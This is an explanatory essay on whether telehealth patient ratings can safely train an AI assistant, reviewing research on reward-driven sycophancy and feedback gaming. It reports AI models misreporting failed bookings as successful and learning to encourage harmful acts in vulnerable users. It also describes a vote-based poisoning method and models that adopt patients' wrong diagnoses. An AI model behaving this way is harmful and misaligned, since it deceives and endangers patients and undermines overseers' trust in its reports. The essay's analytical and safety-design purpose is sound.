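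Patients left a rating after 69.5% of the 68,607 visits in Kambam and colleagues' study, a high rate compared with Montreal, where doctors rated 14.9% of reports. Five stars made up 95% of the patients' ratings, but the share across all visits could be anywhere from 66%, if none of the patients who left no rating would have given five stars, to 97%, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is plausible, but patients who gave no rating did differ from those who did. They were older on average (39.7 years compared with 37.1), and a larger share of them had received no prescription. Calculating from the published percentages, patients rated about 71% of visits with a prescription and 66% of those without. If disappointed patients tend to close the app without answering, the real difference in satisfaction between these two groups of visits is larger than the difference in ratings. Kambam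 and colleagues find it reassuring that the share of antibiotic prescriptions was almost the same in rated and unrated visits (14.8% and 14.2%), but this doesn't show that patients who gave no rating were equally satisfied.

Martinez's study could not address the question because every visit in it had a rating, as NEJM Journal Watch points out. The companion study included 5,000 more visits from the same service and period. Many of these may have been unrated, although the two studies could also have used different inclusion criteria.

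For the telehealth assistant, the most important missing ratings could be those from patients it harmed. Someone who becomes breathless during a chat and calls an ambulance may never reach the rating screen. A patient who gave five stars and developed pneumonia six days later has no reason to reopen the app and change her score.

Ratings also differ between groups of patients, but the direction of the difference is not consistent across studies. *Telehealth satisfaction among patients with chronic diseases* found lower satisfaction among older patients and higher satisfaction among men and graduates, but cites an earlier study in which women were more satisfied. At Included Health, patients had about 20% lower odds of giving five stars than patients 30 years younger, and sex made no clear difference. *Telemedicine Patient Satisfaction Dimensions Moderated by Patient Demographics* reports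 that the influence of gender, income and education depends on which aspect of care the question covers.

If older patients give the telehealth assistant fewer stars, they may be getting worse advice, or they may dislike typing on a phone. Statistical corrections can adjust for which patients leave ratings, but they cannot show which explanation is right without other evidence, such as clinicians' grades of the same conversations. Ratings also vary with who is being rated. At Included Health, male clinicians had 28% lower odds of receiving five stars than female clinicians, after adjustment for prescriptions, diagnosis and visit length. This could reflect patients' prejudice or a real difference in how male and female clinicians talked to them.

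Some ratings may also be strategic. A patient who knows that doctors worry about their scores can give one star to punish a refusal, or hint at a bad review before the doctor decides. A few such patients can have a large effect when nearly everyone else gives top marks. If a doctor averages 4.9 from 100 ratings, five new one-star ratings lower the average to 4.7, a difference that patients on Martinez's platform used to choose between doctors. It's impossible to tell from the stars alone whether a patient was bargaining or honestly disappointed. Businesses can also influence ratings, for example by asking for them only after conversations that seem to have gone well.

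### Whether satisfied patients get safer care

A large body of research on hospitals and clinics is more favourable to patients' opinions. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (2013) covered 55 studies and concluded that better patient experience is associated with safer and more effective care. It warned clinicians against dismissing patients' reports as too subjective.

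King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) were less confident in a more recent review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*. They found 30 relevant studies, all of hospital or specialist care. Seven reported a consistent link between better experience and better safety, six reported none, and 17 had mixed results. No study found that patients with worse experiences received safer care. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They work for a charity that sells patient surveys, so they have an interest in finding a link.

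Some of these links are weaker support for ratings than they seem. One study in the review found that patients who suffered an adverse event in hospital gave lower ratings to their doctors, nurses and overall care. A patient who fell out of bed knows that something went wrong and can reflect it in her rating. This does not mean that patients would notice a harm that nobody had told them about, such as a missed diagnosis.

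King and colleagues suspect that a single overall score is too general to track safety, and that questions about specific things, such as communication, would work better. The idea is reasonable, but their review does not settle it. All six studies that found no link had relied on overall satisfaction, but so had five of the seven that found a consistent link. Studies with several specific questions were also more likely to have mixed results, because they had more chances for one result to disagree with another.

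The best-known evidence on the other side is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). It used a national US survey in which 51,946 adults answered five questions about their care over the past year, four of them on how well doctors communicated. The researchers could check deaths for 36,428 of these adults over an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter, after adjusting for health, income, insurance and earlier use of care. Their health care spending was also 8.8% higher. One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments of little benefit, some of which cause harm.

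Another possible explanation for the association between satisfaction and death is that sicker people depend more on their doctors and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues tested this by excluding people who were in poor health and had three or more chronic diseases, and the association became stronger. That counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but a survey cannot measure everything about a person's health. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012), a published reply, gives methodological reasons why the result might be spurious. In the same survey data, satisfaction was associated with deaths that medical care could not have prevented but not with those it could have, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pleasing patients causes their deaths.

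Fenton's group studied the question again in 92,952 people in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019). When the researchers adjusted only for characteristics such as age and income, satisfaction was not associated with mortality. After they also adjusted for health status, the most satisfied quarter had a 57% higher risk of death, but the association held only for women. They suggest that something about the women who report high satisfaction may explain it. Unnecessary treatment would presumably harm men too, so the mortality result is poor evidence that satisfying patients is dangerous.

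Apart from that result, the antibiotic studies and the hospital research conflict less than they seem to. Most of the hospital studies examine whether patients have a better experience where care is safer, and staff on a well-run ward may both communicate well and prevent falls. The antibiotic studies examine a single decision, on which many patients want something other than what guidelines recommend. Foster's paediatric study contains both patterns. Compared with other doctors, paediatricians had less than half the odds of prescribing an antibiotic and 1.5 times the odds of earning five stars. Yet across all the doctors, parents were more likely to give five stars when their child received an antibiotic.

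Ratings can therefore help a health system find out which clinicians communicate well, and still be higher for the wrong decision about a particular patient. Training a conversational system depends on comparing options for the same patient, because the developer wants to know which of several possible replies to a message is better.

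## What happens when a model is trained for approval

Suppose patients give the telehealth assistant higher ratings, on average, for accurate replies than for inaccurate ones. Developers could then reasonably use average ratings to compare two versions of the assistant. Training on the same ratings is riskier because it searches many possible replies for ones that raise the predicted rating, and the highest ratings may go to replies that patients love but that don't help them. Such replies hardly matter when developers only measure ratings, because the assistant seldom writes them, but training can make them common.

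### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect mathematically. If *r* is the reward model's score for a reply, ideal training changes the probability of each reply so that

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(β × *r*),

where β measures how hard the training pushes for high scores. Developers usually hold β down with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its original behaviour.

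For example, suppose a patient wrongly believes that her breathlessness is only anxiety. At first, 90% of the assistant's possible replies correct her, and the reward model predicts four stars for each of these. The other 10% agree with her. Most of the agreeing replies are vague and would get three stars, but one in five is so warm and confident that it would get five. Agreeing replies therefore average 3.4 stars, well below the replies that correct her. Training changes the mix as follows:

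| Training pressure (β) | Replies that agree with the patient | Average predicted stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 3.94 |
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.03 |
| 2 | 15% | 4.13 |
| 3 | 31% | 4.30 |
| 4 | 55% | 4.55 |

Gentle training makes the advice slightly safer, because correcting replies score better on average. Harder training favours the few five-star replies, all of which are wrong. The average score rises at every step, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

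Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimising a reward can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which answers the reward favours.

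In a live Meta product, a model's reward score rose while user engagement fell. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with a typical 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version, a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own testers, had rated version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. The team now treats a large disagreement between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

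### Sycophancy and feedback gaming

*Sycophancy* is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Feedback gaming* is winning good feedback in ways that do not serve the person giving it. The two often occur together. For example, the telehealth assistant does both if it learns to agree that breathlessness is anxiety because patients reward it for agreeing.

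Feedback gaming and sycophancy can also occur separately. Suppose the booking system fails when the assistant tries to make an appointment, but the assistant tells the patient that she has one. She may well give it five stars, because she cannot see the error. This is feedback gaming but not sycophancy, because she had expressed no opinion for the assistant to flatter. A model can also be sycophantic without being rewarded, as when it agrees with a patient's mistaken diagnosis and gets one star for it.

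Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) introduced the term feedback gaming in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They chose it over an older term, feedback tampering, because "tampering" suggests a lasting change in what people value. A model can game feedback without causing such a change, by exploiting the way people already give it.

A model should agree with a user who is right, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), so agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy. If a patient with a cold says she doesn't need antibiotics, the assistant should agree. A test for sycophancy must therefore first establish whether the patient's claim is true, which requires medical knowledge that her rating doesn't contain.

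### An experiment with simulated therapy

Williams and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company repeatedly trained a chatbot on its users' thumbs. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to thousands of simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
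3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training program makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely. The new version then goes back to step 1.

In the main scenario, simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about problems such as smoking, gambling or violence. They said they were tempted, and they rated the chatbot higher when it encouraged them to give in. The original model almost never did this, but within a few rounds of training it did so regularly. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and suggested how to avoid getting caught.

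It is unlikely that every user would reward bad advice, so the researchers divided the users into two groups. Most gave good ratings only to sound advice, but encouragement could get good ratings from a vulnerable minority. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training leads to this behaviour because treating the two groups differently gets good ratings from both.

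Removing the word "gullible" from the profiles did not stop the chatbot from targeting vulnerable users. In another version of the experiment, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. When both groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to infer from the conversation which group a user belonged to. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

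### Attempts to prevent the harm

The first remedy was to mix in training examples that people had labelled for helpfulness and safety. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. This may be because a model can learn how to behave in general from the safety examples and still learn how to behave with a few users from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

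The second remedy was to have another language model filter out harmful conversations before each round of training, whatever their rating. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked in every scenario. In one scenario, the tool for booking tickets always failed, and the chatbot had learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk them out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter model often failed to recognise this as a problem, although its instructions explained that users could not see the tool's errors.

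Filtering was less effective than expected even for therapy conversations, where the filter could recognise most of the harm. The remaining examples were borderline, but the chatbot still learned from them to give clearly harmful replies. A hospital that removes only the obviously dangerous conversations from its training data could have the same problem.

Standard tests mostly missed these problems. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores were often no worse than before training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from before training disappeared entirely. Adding safety data to the training improved some test scores, but the chatbot still gave harmful advice to vulnerable users.

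A general test misses this kind of fault because its questions lack the cues that set off the behaviour. Reviewing real conversations would do better. If 2% of the telehealth assistant's patients were vulnerable and all of them got harmful replies, a random sample of 100 conversations would have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful reply. But a reviewer would have to recognise the harm, which was easy in the therapy scenario and hard in the booking scenario.

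### How far to trust the simulation

The experiment's main limitation is that a language model, rather than real people, gave all the feedback, following a prompt that described how such a user would react. The results show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so or how consistently. In one scenario, simulated users who followed bad advice always had a good experience afterwards, which the researchers call unrealistic.

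Williams and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with real users because it would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. They argue that the result needs only a small minority of users to give such feedback. That is a fair argument for the 2% result, but real minorities still differ from simulated ones. A real patient may reward bad advice and then punish it days later, after coming to regret it, and such inconsistency would weaken the signal. The same pattern of harm also appeared in three sizes of another model, Gemma-2, so it was not specific to Llama.

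In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens when the model cannot see what each user wants. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be an empathetic listener, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

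Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were in the right. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points, while training without any such users left it unchanged. Asking for an honest answer made little difference, as the figure rose by 11 points for posters who asked and 13 points for those who didn't.

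The model had become more willing to side with all posters, whether they were at fault or in the right. The difference between the two groups was about as clear as before, so the model had not become worse at telling who was at fault. If the same happens in medical advice, giving the assistant more medical knowledge will not be enough, because it could recognise a dangerous symptom and still be too ready to agree that it is nothing serious.

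When Zhang and colleagues gave the model each user's goal during training, the results resembled those of the earlier experiment. The model sided with validation seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. So whether harm is concentrated on a few vulnerable users or spread thinly across all users seems to depend on what the model can detect about each user. Standard sycophancy tests again barely registered the change.

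These users were simulated too. The researchers also examined published models that other teams had trained for empathy. Compared with the models they were built from, five of the six usable ones more often sided with posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. But these models differ in many ways besides their simulated users. The researchers had registered predictions for two of them in advance, and only one clearly behaved as predicted.

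### Whether real people prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, looked for a bias towards agreement in three large datasets in which people had compared AI replies and chosen the better one. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from crowdworkers, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which surveyed people in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right, so human feedback does not simply teach models to flatter.

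Some results differed widely between datasets. When a user made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people are more biased when they judge answers to their own questions, because they often share the mistake in the question. Chatbot Arena's voters do write their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test this idea. If it is right, patient ratings would be especially prone to this bias, because patients always rate conversations about their own beliefs and worries.

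A weak average preference is also less reassuring when ratings are used for training than when they are used for measurement. In the example of the breathless patient, the correct replies were rated higher on average, but training hard on the ratings still led to the wrong ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

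By Sunday OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It didn't need to go through a slow retraining because it still had a fixed copy of that version.

Before the update's release, its results looked good in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

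The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between replies, and how much people use the product. A model trained to win approval should do well on such a test, so the good result was little evidence that the approval was deserved.

OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The company reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the case is good evidence that approval data can contribute to a sycophantic release, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed.

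### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran something closer to that missing experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart reaction from the user. Its predictions closely tracked the real change in heart reactions, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to win hearts.

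The team then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. Training also rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million messages.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 replies | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
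|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained for hearts. Reward models produced the helpfulness and safety scores in offline tests, so the drops do not directly measure harm to users. The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

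The word "bye" appears in the table because people often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. The chatbot trained hardest for hearts learned this pattern, which was of no use to users, and began signing off affectionately, sometimes over and over while the user was still typing.

The sign-offs were the most visible fault but probably not the main source of the extra hearts. In the training data, a message with "bye" was about twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. If that ratio held, the 2,080 extra sign-offs per 100,000 replies would account for about two of the 28 extra hearts. The rest presumably came from changes that were harder to spot. Han and colleagues found that replies had become more cheerful and the biggest gains in hearts were in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

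Two other findings matter more for medicine. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The versions trained for hearts also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original. Many of those questions were probably polite offers of further help, but a clinical assistant needs to ask questions to find out what is wrong.

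*CharacterFlywheel* describes a related problem that Meta's team for chatbot characters noticed later. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end, but not to the clarifying questions before it. Models trained to predict thumbs therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. If the telehealth assistant asks "Do you get out of breath on the stairs?", it might get no thumbs-up, even if the patient's answer reveals pneumonia.

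That team concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. It used them only as additional scores for choosing training examples, which limits how strongly training can optimize for those scores.

### Patients who push back

Conversational models give in to patients too easily even without training on patients' ratings. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Chen and others found that language models complied with illogical medical requests. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which simulates emergency patients who press for care that guidelines advise against, cites earlier work in which models abandoned a correct answer in about 15% of cases to match a user's mistaken belief.

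Newer studies measure the effect of pressure more carefully. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 written cases and asked each model for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted over three turns that she had a particular disease but added no new symptoms, so there was no good reason to change the diagnosis.

The models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then the free-tier models of two widely used assistants, did best, but they still adopted the wrong diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations when it was close to the correct one. Some models also accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna did so 2.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 never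 did.

A simulated patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of those who argued for a specific disease. The models seem to respond to disagreement itself as much as to what the patient believes. Some of the cases are very hard, so the diagnosis a model dropped may have been wrong, but the one the patient suggested was wrong too.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested advice rather than diagnosis. They wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief and argues for it over five turns, and a physician checked the safe answer for each one. Across 20 model configurations, the share of replies that agreed with the unsafe belief developed as follows:

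| Patient's message | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| First question | 5.9% |
| Appeal to her own experience | 58.5% |
| Appeal to friends and family | 39.0% |
| Appeal to articles or videos | 73.4% |
| Direct demand for agreement | 75.7% |

Nearly half of the replies at the middle stage were noncommittal, so the dip there is not a real recovery. The models did worst when patients played down symptoms that needed medical attention, and handling these cases is the telehealth assistant's most important task. Instructions to avoid sycophancy lowered the overall rate from 58% to 44%.

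These figures probably overstate how often a current assistant would fail with real patients. Most of the models were small or had downloadable weights, and the best one, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed in only 21.9% of its replies. The patients followed a script and became more forceful no matter how well the model answered. A reply that included sensible warnings still counted as unsafe if it supported the patient's belief. But the rise from the first message to the second is so large that a test using only opening questions would be very misleading.

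Larger size and medical training help models resist pressure to agree. Manoranjan and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version fine-tuned for medicine. When the patient suggested a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one, the medical version changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for the original. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found larger models much more resistant on questions about ten health records, although strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in.

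None of these studies trained a model on patients' ratings, so they don't show that ratings cause medical sycophancy. They do show that agreeing replies are common enough for training to reinforce. A model that agrees with a third of insistent patients gives a biased reward plenty to amplify, whereas one that practically never agrees with a false belief gives it almost nothing, according to the analysis by Shapira and colleagues.

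### From chatbots to a clinical service

The effect would probably be in the same direction for the telehealth assistant, because the ratings patients gave after they were refused antibiotics suggest that some patients would give good advice low ratings.

Healthcare models would also have access to the kinds of clues that let a model treat people differently. A medical record that mentions anxiety, previous complaints or a preference for natural remedies reveals far more than a favourite colour. Stored information can encourage agreement even without training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Hiding the profile would be a poor solution in medicine, because a clinical assistant needs to know a patient's history, such as whether they have asthma.

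These effects would not be the same size in a clinical service. Meta's 28% gain came mainly from people looking for company or entertainment, and patients seeking medical help have less use for a cheerful goodbye. Simulated users also gave more consistent feedback than patients would. A clinical service has a narrower task than a general chatbot, and its developer can ask clinicians to grade conversations or check later whether patients ended up in hospital. A developer that collects this evidence could find replies that are popular but wrong.

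A clinical service might take longer than OpenAI to notice a problem. The GPT-4o update changed the model's tone in conversations with a huge number of people, and many of them could see the change. If training for approval made the telehealth assistant slightly too reassuring about breathlessness, most patients would recover anyway and be pleased with the advice. The few with pneumonia would look like isolated cases, and the average rating would go up.

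The risk remains if developers leave ratings out of the training data but still use them to choose between versions. Suppose a team writes several candidate prompts for a locked model, tries each one on patients and keeps the one with the best ratings. If one candidate in ten reassures patients too readily, and such candidates always get the best ratings as a result, the chance of choosing a bad prompt is 19% for a team that tries two and 88% for a team that tries 20.

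## Turning ratings into a usable training signal

The more influence ratings have over an assistant, the more their faults matter. Ratings have little influence if a low one only flags a conversation for a clinician to review, and far more if developers train the assistant solely to raise its predicted rating. Choosing prompts by their ratings also gives ratings a lot of influence, even though it involves no training.

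### Four uses, from safest to riskiest

The safest way to use patient ratings is to choose conversations for clinicians to review. A misleading rating then wastes a few minutes of a clinician's time but cannot change the assistant by itself. Ratings can help a team find where patients were confused or annoyed. Conversations not chosen this way may still be unsafe, so clinicians also need to review some of those at random.

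Written comments help more than stars because they can point to the fault. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 real complaints about chatbot replies and had two language models revise each reply, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. These figures are unreliable because an AI judge decided whether each problem was resolved, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's. The judge was much more reliable in a controlled experiment with errors planted in good answers, where the smaller model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without.

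But in the controlled experiment, the model giving feedback had information identifying the error, which patients often lack. In the real conversations, the judge could check only whether the revision did what the user asked. If a patient complains that the telehealth assistant should have sent her for antibiotics, a revision that does so would count as a success even if she doesn't need them. A clinician should therefore read any comment about medical content before a developer uses it in training.

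AI judges also missed real improvements. When only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, a strong judge preferred it in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. This may partly explain why *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on users' feedback improved scores on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

A riskier use of ratings is to choose between replies that clinicians or a well-tested safety check have already accepted. The assistant can then learn from ratings which wording, length or tone patients prefer, but not which advice is right, since the advice in every reply has already been accepted.

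If the assistant writes four replies and the system picks the one with the highest predicted rating, no reply can become more than four times as common as before, because it can be picked only if it is among the four. A harmful reply that slips past the safety check once in 1,000 conversations would appear at most four times in 1,000. But if the developer trains the assistant on the chosen replies and repeats the process, the limit multiplies by four each round. After five rounds it is 4⁵, or 1,024 times, which is too high to protect against that harmful reply, so someone has to test the safety check again in each round.

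The third use is to train a reward model on ratings and make it one objective among several, as Meta did with heart reactions. This can teach the assistant what patients like across far more situations than people could review, but all the medical judgement has to come from the other objectives. Han and colleagues found that hearts tended to correlate positively with helpfulness but negatively with safety. When training adds up the scores, a high predicted rating can make up for poor safety. Suppose a careful reply scores 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for predicted rating, and a falsely reassuring one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If ratings make up 30% of the total and safety the rest, the careful reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.71. If ratings make up 50%, the falsely reassuring reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.70.

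Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, although they did not test this. Similarly, the assistant could be rewarded for patient ratings only where the safety score is at least 0.8. This would exclude the reassuring reply however much patients liked it, but only if false reassurance brings the safety score below 0.8.

If ratings are the only reward, nothing discourages the assistant from flattering patients or falsely reassuring them. It learns whatever raises ratings, and the developer can't tell from the ratings which of the learned behaviors are good care. Using ratings alone is defensible only where every option is harmless, such as in the wording of a greeting.

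### Consent and better questions

A patient who leaves a star rating has not obviously agreed to let a company train on her conversation. The telehealth company should ask her separately, explain that refusing will not affect her care, and store her answer with the conversation. If she withdraws her consent before training, the company can delete the record. If she withdraws it afterwards, the company may have to retrain from an earlier version of the model, so it needs a list of the conversations used to train each version. The company also needs to remove names and phone numbers, but the conversations will still contain a lot of private information.

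A single star rating mixes the assistant's manner with its advice. The company could instead ask, at the end of the chat, whether the explanation was clear and whether the patient felt able to say everything. A week later it could ask whether she got better and whether she saw a doctor. The first answers can help train the assistant's manner. The later ones should go to clinicians, because a patient may recover despite bad advice.

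Asking patients about a particular reply also helps. *CharacterFlywheel* found that its models of user reactions relied too much on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the quality of the last reply. An ordinary answer would look good if the patient had been cheerful from the start.

Comments also need sorting, because many reflect one person's circumstances. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. Their sorting model classified 47.9% of complaints as applying to everyone who might ask the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications. In medicine, the personal comments matter too. If a patient responds to advice about a painkiller by mentioning that she is pregnant, the assistant should have asked about pregnancy first.

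### Comparing like with like

Some kinds of conversation get better ratings than others, whatever the reply. At Meta, the balance of positive and negative reactions differed so much between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation. The telehealth assistant's reward model could learn that conversations about sore throats get more stars when they end in an appointment than when they end in advice to rest.

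One correction is to subtract the average rating for similar cases. Suppose sore-throat chats average 4.2 stars when the assistant advises rest and 4.7 when it suggests an appointment. Five stars would count as +0.8 in the first group and +0.3 in the second. The company must group chats by advice as well as complaint, because if it groups all sore throats together, the assistant can still gain half a star by sending everyone to a doctor. With separate groups, ratings can only reward a better explanation of the same advice.

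The company can correct for uneven response rates by giving more weight to ratings from groups that seldom rate. If half of younger patients leave a rating but only a quarter of older ones do, each older patient's rating should count twice as much. This corrects only for recorded differences between patients, so the company should also follow up on unfinished conversations, some of which may have ended in an emergency.

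A few people can also dominate the data, sometimes on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and votes. The user gets the model to produce a false claim among its varied answers, then votes for that answer. After training on such votes, the model absorbed made-up facts and false financial news and wrote less secure code. Someone selling a cough remedy could try the same with the telehealth assistant.

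Capping how many ratings one patient can contribute to each update would make manipulation harder, although an attacker could open more accounts. It would also limit the influence of people who give feedback unusually often. In a study of an AI scribe, for example, one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments.

### A five-star reply as a negative example

The most dangerous ratings are high ones for unsafe advice. Software can remove some of them, but filters failed in the simulated therapy experiments, and Han and colleagues saw only marginal improvement when they filtered unsafe examples out of their heart data, so clinicians also have to read some of the conversations.

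Suppose a 62-year-old man tells the telehealth assistant that he has had a cold for nine days. He was getting better, but yesterday his fever came back, and he now has to stop for breath on the stairs. His wife is worried, but he would rather not bother a doctor. The assistant replies kindly that coughs often last three weeks and that rest and warm drinks should be enough. He gives the reply five stars and comments that it put his mind at rest.

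A clinician who reads the conversation without seeing the star rating marks the reply as unsafe. A fever that returns after improving, together with new breathlessness, can mean pneumonia, and the patient needs to be examined that day. She writes the reply he should have received, which thanks him for mentioning the stairs, explains why the fever matters and tells him when to call an ambulance.

The two replies now form a training pair, with the five-star reply as the worse one. If *r* is the reward model's score, its error on the pair is

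−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(better) − *r*(worse))))).

A reward model trained on star ratings might score the clinician's reply at 1 and the five-star reply at 2, which gives an error of 1.31. If further training changes the scores to 2.5 and 1, the error falls to 0.20, and the assistant no longer gets a higher score for reassuring patients like him.

The clinician's reply should be as warm as the original. If the safe replies in such pairs are usually curt, the reward model can reduce its error by scoring curt replies higher, without learning anything about fevers. The same method can correct the signal from good replies that received one star, such as a well-explained refusal of antibiotics, by making them the preferred reply in a pair.

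### Having clinicians relabel a sample

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* shows how this review could be done. Independent clinicians graded up to 102 randomly chosen conversations from each arm of the trial, without knowing the study's design or which language model was used. They scored safety, appropriateness and completeness separately and, for some steps, also scored how well the result matched what the patient wanted. Separate scores are useful because a safe reply can still leave out something important.

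Relabelling a sample estimates how many unsafe conversations received high ratings, but it does not correct the ratings in the rest of the data. Suppose the telehealth company has 10,000 five-star conversations and clinicians find unsafe replies in 6 of a random 300. The best estimate is that 200 of the 10,000 are unsafe, with a plausible range from about 70 to 430, and nearly all of them are still in the data with five stars. The company can either limit training to conversations that clinicians have read, or use the clinicians' labels to build a better filter and test it on a fresh sample.

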